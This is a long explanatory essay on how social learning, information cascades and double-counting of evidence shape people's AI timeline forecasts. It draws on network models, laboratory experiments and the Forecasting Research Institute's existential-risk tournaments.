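Avoiding the bias entirely is hard. DeMarzo and colleagues showed that *n* fully rational people who know who hears whom can pool all their evidence within *n*² rounds, or 16 rounds for four people. But Ines would need to know whom each of her friends had spoken to and how much of each new date came from something she had already counted. This would be much easier if her friends gave her their reasons, since she can recognise an experiment she has already heard about, even when someone else describes it.

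### When a crowd of averagers gets the right answer

Golub and Jackson ask when a very large group of people with this bias would still arrive at the truth. They assume that everyone starts with an independent, imperfect estimate that is not systematically too high or too low. As the group grows, its final date then gets arbitrarily close to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps half the influence and her starting estimate is typically off by 12 years, the group will typically be off by at least 6 years, even if it has ten thousand members.

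It takes surprisingly little attention to give someone that much influence. In one of their examples, everyone listens to a single leader and to themselves, and the leader listens to herself and a little to everyone else. If each follower gives the leader weight *a*, and she gives the followers weight *b* in total, her influence is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose each follower gives 90% weight to their own view and 10% to a central forecaster's, and she gives 10% in total to theirs. She has half the influence, however many followers there are. If she gives them 30%, her influence falls to a quarter. If she ignores them, she has all of it, like the published report. A report could therefore distort its readers' views less if its revisions took account of their forecasts, provided they made those forecasts independently rather than copying the report.

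Direct attention can also be a poor guide to influence. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives 90% weight to the person in front and 10% to the person behind. The person at the front gives 90% to herself and 10% to the person behind her. In a long line she has 89% of the influence, but if a survey asked everyone whom they listen to, only one other person would name her.

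Popularity does much less harm when attention is mutual. If everyone listens to the people who listen to them and weights all their contacts equally, a person's influence is their share of all the contacts in the network. In a group of a thousand where everyone else has ten contacts, someone with a hundred has an influence of about 1%. More generally, Golub and Jackson prove that a crowd will learn the truth if no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives out and no small group ignores nearly everyone else. They thought this left more hope for naive learners than earlier work had suggested.

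For AI timelines, the assumption about starting estimates is probably the weakest part of the theory. If everyone starts with the same mistaken idea of how quickly AI improves, equal influence will not correct it. Concentrated influence also sometimes helps, as Golub and Jackson acknowledge, when the influential person has far better information than everyone else. If three researchers' estimates are each typically off by 12 years, their average is typically off by about 7. If a report's estimate is typically off by only 5 years, the researchers will usually be more accurate if they converge on its date.

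Many people start with no estimate of their own. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to groups that include them. Each uninformed person is in effect assigned to the nearest person who has evidence, and that person's evidence gains influence in proportion to the total number of contacts held by everyone assigned to her. Suppose only four people in an office of a hundred have made a forecast, everyone has equally many contacts, and one of the four is the nearest source for seventy people while the others have ten each. Her forecast gets about 70% of the influence. The date the office settles on is then about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts, even though four people made one. A network that would combine a hundred forecasts well can therefore do badly if only a few people have made one.

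### Listeners who allow for repetition

Bayesian learners combine evidence according to the rules of probability and consider why others said what they said. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) study a sequence of these learners, who each choose between two options. Each learner has some private evidence and sees the choices of some earlier learners, who are selected at random by a process that everyone understands.

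If arbitrarily strong evidence occasionally turns up for either option, these people learn the truth in almost any reasonable network. The main requirement is that later people are nearly certain to observe someone fairly recent, so that new evidence reaches them. If there is a limit to how strong the evidence can be, people fail to learn the truth in most networks, as in an ordinary cascade. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that certain random networks allow learning even then. For example, if someone occasionally sees nobody else's choice, that person has to rely on their own evidence, and people who see their choice can learn from it.

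It is also harder for a prominent source to mislead Bayesians than people who average. Golub and Jackson compare their result with an early version of this paper, in which a small group prevents learning only if it is the sole source of information for an unlimited number of others. Among people who average, a small group prevents learning as long as everyone keeps giving it some attention. In the worked example, Bayesian researchers would count the report once and stay at 2036.3, however often they reread it.

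Nobody in a real office can keep track of all this. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, a review of Bayesian and rule-of-thumb models, point out that a Bayesian needs a reliable model of the world and complex conjectures about how everyone else behaves. They also say that Bayesian models tend strongly towards consensus, even when the consensus is wrong, and so explain lasting disagreement poorly. But they did not think there was enough evidence to choose between the rules of thumb that people might use instead. Real groups may well contain both Bayesians and people who use rules of thumb, which Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) modelled and tested in experiments in India and Mexico.

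### People who keep some of their first view

DeGroot's model also has trouble with lasting disagreement, since any connected group that settles down settles on one date. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people never entirely let go of the view they started with. If person *i* gives weight *λ*ᵢ to what she hears and the rest to her first view, her date follows

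*p*ᵢ(*t*) = *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ(0).

If every *λ*ᵢ is 1, this is DeGroot's model. If the *λ*s are below 1 and people start with different dates, they generally settle on different dates.

Suppose the three researchers each give 20% weight to their own first date in every round, 10% to the published 2030, and 70% to the group's average. They settle at about 2033.3, 2034.3 and 2036.5, so their initial 16-year spread shrinks to about 3 years but never disappears. Their average ends at 2034.7 instead of 2030. A modest attachment to their first views preserves most of their evidence, because the final average gives two-thirds weight to the average of their first dates and one-third to the published date.

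In this model, a person's first view is roughly their independent impression. But people should change an independent impression when they see new evidence, and the model keeps the first view fixed. Someone who started with an implausible date will keep pulling the group towards it. We also can't tell from the model whether someone holds on to their first view because they have good private evidence or because they are stubborn.

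### Groups that rarely talk to each other

AI forecasters agree closely within groups and disagree between them, and repeatedly averaging each other's forecasts can produce this pattern for a long time. For example, one group of three might start at 2028, 2030 and 2035 (average 2031), and another at 2045, 2050 and 2058 (average 2051). In each round, everyone's new forecast gives 99% weight to their own group's average and 1% to the other group's.

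After one round, each group agrees exactly, at 2031.2 and 2050.8, but the 20-year gap between the groups has shrunk by only 0.4 years. The gap shrinks by 2% each round, so it is still more than 16 years after ten rounds and takes about 34 rounds to halve. Members of each group would still approach agreement quickly if they were less willing to change their dates. If everyone gave half of the weight to their own previous date, disagreements within a group would halve each round, and the first group's 7-year spread would shrink to a few days after ten rounds.

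Golub and Jackson explain that the time to reach consensus depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix *T* in absolute value. This eigenvalue is the fraction of a particular pattern of disagreement that survives each round. In this example it is 0.98, so 98% of the difference between the two groups survives each round. In related work, they find that homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another, slows consensus because it makes such differences between groups last longer.

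None of this shows which group is right, or whether either is. Golub and Jackson give the example of a society in which everyone listens to one person. It agrees at once but learns nothing from anyone else. A society in which people mostly keep their own views, but give a small, equal weight to everyone's, agrees very slowly and ends up close to the truth.

DeMarzo and colleagues found that repeated averaging also lines up people's views on different subjects along a single spectrum. In the example, the only disagreement left after one round is between the two groups. If they talk in the same way about how dangerous AI will be, or how fast computer chips will improve, the same two groups will soon be divided on those questions too. People could then predict Ines's timeline from her view on an apparently unrelated question, because she picked up both from the same colleagues.

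A published forecast that both groups read would narrow the gap between them much faster than their occasional contact does. If everyone gave it 5% weight, taken from the 99% they give their own group, the gap would fall to less than 10 years after ten rounds, compared with about 16 without it. If two groups stay far apart for years, they are probably not both relying heavily on the same published forecast, unless they hold very firmly to their first views.

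Two groups of forecasters may each rely on a different public report. If the first group gives 10% weight to a report with a 2030 forecast, the second gives 10% to one with a 2050 forecast, and each gives 1% to the other group, their forecasts settle almost 17 years apart. Members of each group might talk often in private and sincerely believe that these conversations produced the agreement within their group.

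Selection could also produce two tight clusters without anyone influencing anyone. Going by the models, selection and influence should differ in what happens after a person joins a group. If Ines joined her new group because she already agreed with it, her forecast date need not move when she arrives. If the group's conversation produces the agreement, a newcomer with a different date should move quickly towards the others in the first few rounds, and much more slowly after that.

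## Laboratory experiments on copying and discussion

When a forecaster joins a new group, nobody can be sure what evidence she already has or whose forecasts she has read. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what evidence each person gets and whose answers each person sees, so selection and shared news can't explain any agreement that follows. None of the experiments described here was about AI. The participants, mostly students, guessed which urn a ball had come from, how many items were in a container, or how many crimes the police had recorded in a year.

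### Trusting one's own evidence too much

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with a game. The experimenter secretly chose one of two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were light, and two-thirds of those in the other were dark. Each participant drew a ball in private and then, in turn, announced which urn they thought had been chosen. They earned money if they were right. If the first announcements match, later players do best to repeat them, whatever ball they have drawn themselves. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the first announcements matched.

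People can give identical answers while still using their own evidence, since that evidence may point the same way. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (2004), Çelen and Kariv therefore had participants reveal their beliefs as well as their choices.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type to see whether people copied as often as they should have. For each situation, he estimated from the data how often a player's own signal was wrong. A player who wants to be right should go against her signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players failed to do it more than half the time. Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper of the same title reports that they earned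 53% of what was possible in these situations, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller version of the same bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the players knew the true figure. When few players had faced a situation, chance could make his estimate badly wrong. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that the average player went against her signal once it was 61% likely to be wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Players who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in his analysis. Players who should have kept to their own signal did so 92% of the time.

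By this measure, players who should have followed others earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them. But random guessing also scores high on this measure. If the best choice is right 65% of the time, tossing a coin earns 77% of what the best choice would. The same team also ran a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias nearly disappeared, so the bias may depend a lot on the set-up.

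In the office example, Ines faced odds of 1.3 to 1 against her own signal, so she should have joined the other two in saying "soon". By either estimate, the average player in her place would have said "late", and the fourth speaker would have learned her evidence. Real cascades therefore probably start later and rest on more evidence than the 1992 model implies.

### Giving up good evidence to a crowd

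March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, varied how accurate people's own evidence was. Seven players announced guesses in turn, each with a signal that was right two-thirds of the time. Eight others watched and made guesses that nobody else saw, using signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

A watcher whose signal was right 86% of the time should always have followed it over the majority's guesses. Players who copy add no evidence, and a run of identical guesses in this game contained at most two signals' worth of evidence. Two signals that are each right two-thirds of the time shift the odds by 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, while an 86% signal shifts them by 6 to 1. But when guesses against her signal outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average watcher with an 86% signal followed the majority. These watchers would have done better without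 seeing anyone else's guesses.

Watchers with 57% signals made the opposite mistake. When a single guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentives favoured following the guess by 1.75 to 1. March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find out why. When computers known to guess rationally replaced the seven players, watchers with weak signals learned fairly well from short runs of guesses. They did worse with human players because they wrongly assumed that those players paid little attention to their own signals.

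That doesn't explain why people gave up strong signals. In another experiment, watchers saw the seven players' signals directly, so they didn't have to interpret anyone's guesses. The average watcher still abandoned an 86% signal when the incentives favoured keeping it by 1.4 to 1. Watchers seem to have been bad at weighing one strong piece of evidence against several weaker ones.

Whether people copy too much or too little depends on the person and on how good their own evidence is. Watchers divided almost equally into successful learners, people who followed the crowd too readily and people who clung to their own signals. An employee of an AI company who has seen something remarkable, and finds that dozens of outsiders disagree with her, is in roughly the position of a watcher with an 86% signal, except that nobody has told her how reliable her evidence is.

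### Counting one source several times

The urn games can't easily show whether people recognise repeated evidence, because each player has to guess how the earlier players reasoned. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, avoided this problem by using computers as the sources. Students in Bonn estimated the number of items in an imaginary container from four equally reliable computer signals. In one task the true number was 10 and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Half the students saw these four numbers. The other half saw the first signal, 12, and then its average with each of the others (10.5, 11 and 6).

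Both groups had the same information, since anyone who has the 12 can calculate the 9 from the 10.5. The best estimate in both cases is the average of the original signals, 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers in the second version gets 9.88, because the first signal has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 among students who saw the original signals and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. The answers differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks.

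Enke and Zimmermann express the size of the mistake as *χ*, which is 0 for someone who removes all the repetition and 1 for someone who removes none. If *s*₁ is the first signal, *m* the average of all four signals and *m*₋₁ the average of the other three, the person's estimate is

*m* + (3/8) × *χ* × (*s*₁ − *m*₋₁).

Suppose a report says 2030 and three colleagues each have equally good evidence for 2045. Each colleague averages the two dates and tells Ines 2037 or 2038. If she has also read the report, she should count it only once and conclude 2041. With a *χ* of 1, she would treat all four forecasts as independent and say 2035 or 2036. A *χ* of 0.68, the median in the main experiment according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, would give about 2037.

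Most people removed either nearly all the repetition or hardly any, and few made a partial correction. The students had passed a test on how the numbers were produced, and tripling the payment made them spend longer on the problem without improving their answers. The mistake cost them almost half of their average earnings for accuracy. Its size varied between versions of the experiment. Median *χ* was only 0.24 when students could take as long as they liked over the instructions, and 0.39 in a version with other small changes.

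The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages. It came back when Enke and Zimmermann gave people more messages based on the same two signals, although the arithmetic was no harder. It shrank considerably when people alternated between the original signals and the averages, which forced them to notice the difference. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing had a similar effect. Evidently, most people could do the sums but didn't realise they needed to.

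The follow-up closest to AI timelines used newspaper reports of economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast of national output and had also published its own, different forecast. Participants read about both, then gave their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. They again seemed to count the institute's view twice. Someone who reads an AI forecaster's own date and then a survey that includes that forecaster could easily make the same mistake.

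### When everyone has heard the same people

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people account for repetition in information they get from other people. Each participant received a number and had to enter the sum of that number and all the earlier participants' numbers. When participants went one at a time, they could do this easily by adding their own number to the previous person's entry, which already included all the earlier numbers. In an earlier draft by Eyster and colleagues, 75% of participants did this. The others counted some earlier numbers more than once, which caused only mild errors.

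The damage was much greater when four people moved at a time. Suppose that everyone's number is 1. The first four people enter 1, and the next four correctly enter 5. A person in the third round who adds the four 5s to her own 1 gets 21, but only nine people have received a number so far, because each 5 includes the same four first-round numbers. To get 9, she has to subtract three times the first-round total. If nobody in the third or fourth round corrects for the repetition, the people in the fourth round enter 85 instead of 13.

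People subtracted in this way 16% of the time overall, and 35% of the time when it was most clearly needed. Their later entries were far too extreme. On average, they would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone before them.

AI forecasters' conversations look more like the second version. Ines talks to several colleagues in the same month. They have all heard the same earlier forecasters, and none of their dates reflects everything the others know. She may even need to move away from a widely shared date after hearing it from several people, because she has already given it too much weight, though this would look odd to her colleagues.

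Other network experiments give mixed results. Enke and Zimmermann list the four-person experiment by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber among those whose participants seemed to double-count, but they also cite several that double-counting explains less well.

### Averagers and Bayesians

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tried to measure how many people average and how many reason as Bayesians. They ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a university in Mexico. Participants in small networks repeatedly guessed which of two possibilities was true, seeing their neighbours' guesses after each round. The researchers assumed that everyone was one type or the other, and estimated from the guesses that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians.

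These shares come from fitting a model that allows only two types, and many people may do something in between. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) discusses the study in the same journal and is worth reading alongside it for anyone relying on the exact percentages. But the difference between the two samples fits Enke and Zimmermann's finding that people with higher school grades and test scores double-counted less. AI researchers are probably more like the students than the villagers, though about half of the students were still averaging.

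Chandrasekhar and colleagues also studied which networks stop people from ever learning the truth. Suppose four friends each hear from the other three and one outsider, and each repeats the most common answer, counting their own. If all four start out wrong, they stay wrong forever, even if everyone else is right. This can't happen if they state dates and average them, because each outsider's date shifts the average a little. Friends who tell each other only that their timelines are "short" could stay wrong in the same way.

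### When seeing other people's estimates helps

People in the cascade games had to choose between two answers, but participants in two well-known experiments could revise numerical estimates. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Some saw the average of their group's previous answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw none. Seeing others' answers made the estimates more similar without making the group's average significantly more accurate. It also made the students more confident.

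Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and let them revise their estimates twice. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one person was connected to everybody. When contacts were equal, the average became more accurate even as estimates became more similar. When one person was at the centre, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped or hurt accuracy depending on whether that estimate lay on the same side of the average as the true answer.

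All these results can occur in a small example where the right answer is 100 and four people start with estimates of 100, 110, 160 and 190.

| How people revise | New estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 100, 110, 160, 190 | 140 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 120, 125, 150, 165 | 140 |
| The best two move a tenth of the way to the average, the others halfway | 104, 113, 150, 165 | 133 |
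| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 110 | 105, 110, 135, 150 | 125 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 190 | 145, 150, 175, 190 | 165 |

If everyone moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 140, but the typical individual's error falls from 54 to 44 because the estimates are closer together. (Individuals' average squared error always equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their estimates, so narrowing the spread reduces individual errors even if nobody has learned anything.) However, an outsider who now sees estimates from 120 to 165 might rule out 100. Lorenz and colleagues likewise found that as the range shrank, the truth moved towards its edge or outside it.

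The average improves when the people furthest from the truth move the most. Becker and colleagues found that less accurate people in their groups revised more, which gave the more accurate people greater influence even though everyone had the same number of contacts.

Network shape is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Lorenz's groups had no central person either. Everyone in a group who saw other people's answers saw the same ones. A more likely explanation is that accuracy and stubbornness were less closely related on Lorenz's questions. Hardly anyone knows the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, so people who happen to guess well have little reason to stick to their answers. Lorenz also had only a dozen groups, about a third as many as Becker, and could easily have missed a modest improvement in the average.

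### From urns to AI timelines

Ines's friend at dinner could describe the experiment behind her forecast date, and Ines could ask questions about it. The laboratory participants saw only guesses, averages or signals, not arguments. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what happens when people share numbers, but very little about what happens when they share reasons. Forecasting tournaments in which experts argued about AI are closer to the dinner conversation.

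The experimenters also told participants much more about their sources than AI forecasters know about theirs. Enke and Zimmermann's students knew exactly which messages contained the first signal and that all the signals were equally reliable. Someone who hears five similar dates for AGI has to find out for herself whether they come from one report. Double counting is therefore probably more common among AI forecasters, although one who knows the field well may recognise a copied date at once.

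Experimenters can reveal the answers to laboratory questions within minutes, but this feedback doesn't reliably stop people from double counting. Enke and Zimmermann let participants trade on their estimates, told them the true value after every round and showed them their profits and losses. The participants learned little, if anything, and people forecasting AGI don't get this feedback.

Participants in urn experiments lose a few euros if they guess wrong, but they don't risk their reputation among colleagues. The laboratory results therefore leave out reputational herding, and may understate how much AI forecasters copy each other in public. They also leave out the attention that forecasters can get for a startling date, which discourages copying.

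*Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát, 2023) studied 27,624 loans on the American site Prosper, where people lent their own money and could see the most recent contributions before making theirs. It counted lenders as copying when they put in similar amounts one after another. People who copied lenders with good records tended to fund loans that borrowers repaid, while people who copied lenders with poor records did not. This isn't an experiment, and lenders may choose similar amounts for other reasons, but the result fits Becker's finding that a central person can help or harm a group.

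Lenders on Prosper could judge one another by years of repaid and unpaid loans, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly. Some of the people who hold most firmly to their dates expect AGI within a few years and others expect it decades from now, so they can't all be accurate like the stubborn people who improved the average in Becker's groups.

Saying where a date came from would be an easy remedy to try. Enke and Zimmermann's students made better use of repeated information once something drew their attention to the repetition, and Sam Clarke similarly urged people to be clear about whom they were deferring to. The students still had to know the original signal to remove it, so "I mostly took this from the report, which says 2030" would help Ines more than "I'm partly deferring".

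## Forecasting tournaments in which experts argued about AI

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and included a few questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Unlike participants in the laboratory, these forecasters explained their reasoning to one another in writing. If forecasters readily agree once they have heard each other's evidence, their forecasts should have converged over the four months.

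About half the participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on some large-scale risk. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the full report lists 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, which makes 80, so the two totals are probably swapped.

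### Four stages, and what the organisers paid for

The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and discussed the questions within their own group, either superforecasters or experts. The two groups argued with each other only after that, months into the tournament. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

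The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant gave her own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and she scored better the closer those predictions were. Tetlock and two colleagues had proposed measures of this kind in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) for subjects where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly to be useful. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and rewarded accuracy on questions with an early answer.

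Suppose Ines had taken part and thought advanced AI would arrive in 2035, but expected the median superforecaster to say 2060 and the median expert 2045. If the actual medians were 2060 and 2046, she would score very well without moving her own forecast towards either group's. Reciprocal scoring therefore shouldn't cause the bunching that Morris and Shin's model predicts when people want to match one another.

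Scoring participants on how well they predict each other's forecasts also rewards them for knowing the other participants. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, and this may fully explain the difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' views also gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. That is weak evidence that the lower estimates are correct.

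### Narrower within one group, still far from the other

One question asked for the year in which a single AI system would first pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game quickly. Another asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Hadshar gives these medians:

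| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (asked afterwards) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

After months of discussion, the superforecasters' date was still 14 years later than the experts'. The last row also fits badly with the others, because the superforecasters gave AGI a lower chance by 2070 than they had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. The definitions differ, and nobody was paid for the later answers, but the superforecasters' answers depend so much on the wording that they probably don't have one firm date in mind.

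Between the start and the end, the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI moved closer together (their standard deviation fell by 38%), while the AI experts' dates moved further apart (their standard deviation rose by 35%). On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the AI experts' spread more than tripled.

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so one person could have caused the tripling. Suppose their forecasts were 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the person at 40% dropped to 11%. The standard deviation would triple and the median would still be 46%. The fall among superforecasters is more informative, since about thirty of them answered each question, but it doesn't show that they persuaded each other. About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, according to a commenter under the Institute's announcement. If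 people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the spread would shrink without anyone changing a forecast. Some participants also remembered seeing baffling answers, such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, and correcting such mistakes also narrows the spread.

These figures also combine all the teams in a group, and members of each team can come to agree while the teams stay apart. Suppose one team of two starts at 2040 and 2060 and another at 2060 and 2080. If each pair settles on its own average, they end at 2050 and 2070. Both teams now agree internally, but the standard deviation across all four people has fallen by only 29% because the team averages are still 20 years apart. The superforecasters' 38% drop could therefore reflect close agreement within teams or a mild narrowing across all forecasts.

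The two groups' forecasts moved closer together on at least one AI question. The experts initially forecast that the largest AI training run of 2030 would use far more computing power than the superforecasters expected. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. One reader of the results thought the experts' initial forecasts were already too low and that the discussion made them much worse.

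The groups disagreed most about the danger from AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". According to the Institute's announcement, few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

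### Why so few people changed their minds

In the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement in forecasts. They write that it would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians who weighed the evidence carefully, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. As support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other participants would forecast.

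This evidence fits their explanation, but it would also fit a reasonable disagreement. Someone could reason carefully, expect modest progress on the next two years' tests, and still think that AI will become very dangerous once it passes human level. Her forecasts would then be ordinary in the short run and extreme in the long run. Her mistake about other people's views is harder to explain this way. Having friends who mostly agree with her might explain it, though people often assume that strangers think as they do even without such friends.

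Participants tended to blame the format. One commented under the Institute's announcement that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but possibly never in a comment thread. By the time superforecasters and experts could argue with each other, people were tired, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forum. These conditions surely reduced persuasion, but they can't be the whole explanation if the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either.

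They also had a lot to cover. In an account quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread persuasion "too thinly over 59 questions". He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was in easing one person's doubt on one point, which he did by sharing a reason rather than a number. The man found it mysterious that an AI could understand causes, but he began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer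 scientist who had developed a mathematics of causation.

McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. Another participant, a sceptic of AI risk, complained that the worried side had only a surface-level understanding of the subject. So the participants may also have had little new evidence to give each other, and repeating a well-known argument to someone who has already rejected it is unlikely to change her mind.

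There is also a dispute about whether the organisers' materials influenced the answers through anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, and one each of 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. One critic thought the experts had been unwilling to stray far from these figures. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had seen 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to exceed it. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had borrowed the steps of a published risk estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers. These forecasters may have thought of the results as their own despite using his method.

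The wording of a question can affect answers about tiny probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave risk estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Anchoring may well explain some of the agreement among experts, but it explains the gap between experts and superforecasters poorly. Everyone had access to the same list, and a shared anchor should bring their forecasts closer together unless superforecasters were much better at resisting it.

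The superforecasters predicted a later date for advanced AI than one prominent public forecast did. When the tournament closed, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. The tournament's definition of advanced AI fell between these two, according to Hadshar, yet the superforecasters said 2060. They knew about Metaculus, since the teams' summaries include the argument that its AI forecasts were biased towards optimism, so they did not simply copy its forecast. They may still have taken their doubts about it from one another.

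### Different circles before the tournament began

Many experts but few superforecasters had social ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk very seriously. According to the full report, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruist meetup. Commenters often cite these figures as evidence that selection explains the gap. The report also states that 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

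The meetup figures show that the groups came from different circles, but they can't show whether the meetups changed anyone's views. People who already worried about AI may have sought out others who did, or experts who weren't worried may have become so by attending. Attending once is also a very loose measure of contact.

Suppose attendance explained the whole gap, with attendees in both groups giving one probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and everyone else giving another. The groups differ by 25 points in their forecasts and by 33 points in attendance, so (treating medians as averages) the attendees' probability would have to be 25/0.33, or about 76 points, higher, which is hard to believe. But at most 15 experts answered that question, and the 42% attendance figure also covers specialists in nuclear war and climate. If everyone in that small group had attended a meetup,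 a difference of about 27 points would explain the gap. Comparing attendees with non-attendees among the same kind of expert would be far more informative than comparing experts with superforecasters.

The experts also had to be willing to spend months arguing with strangers about human extinction. A commenter suggested that this attracts people who are open to unusual ideas, and that their openness may also affect whether they find arguments about AI persuasive, but nobody tested this. Joining was a less unusual choice for superforecasters, who already had forecasting as a hobby.

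### Eight weeks of argument between opposed camps

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy (which funded the project) and by other effective altruists.

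For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Much of that time went to looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. From start to finish, the sceptics' median estimate of that risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%.

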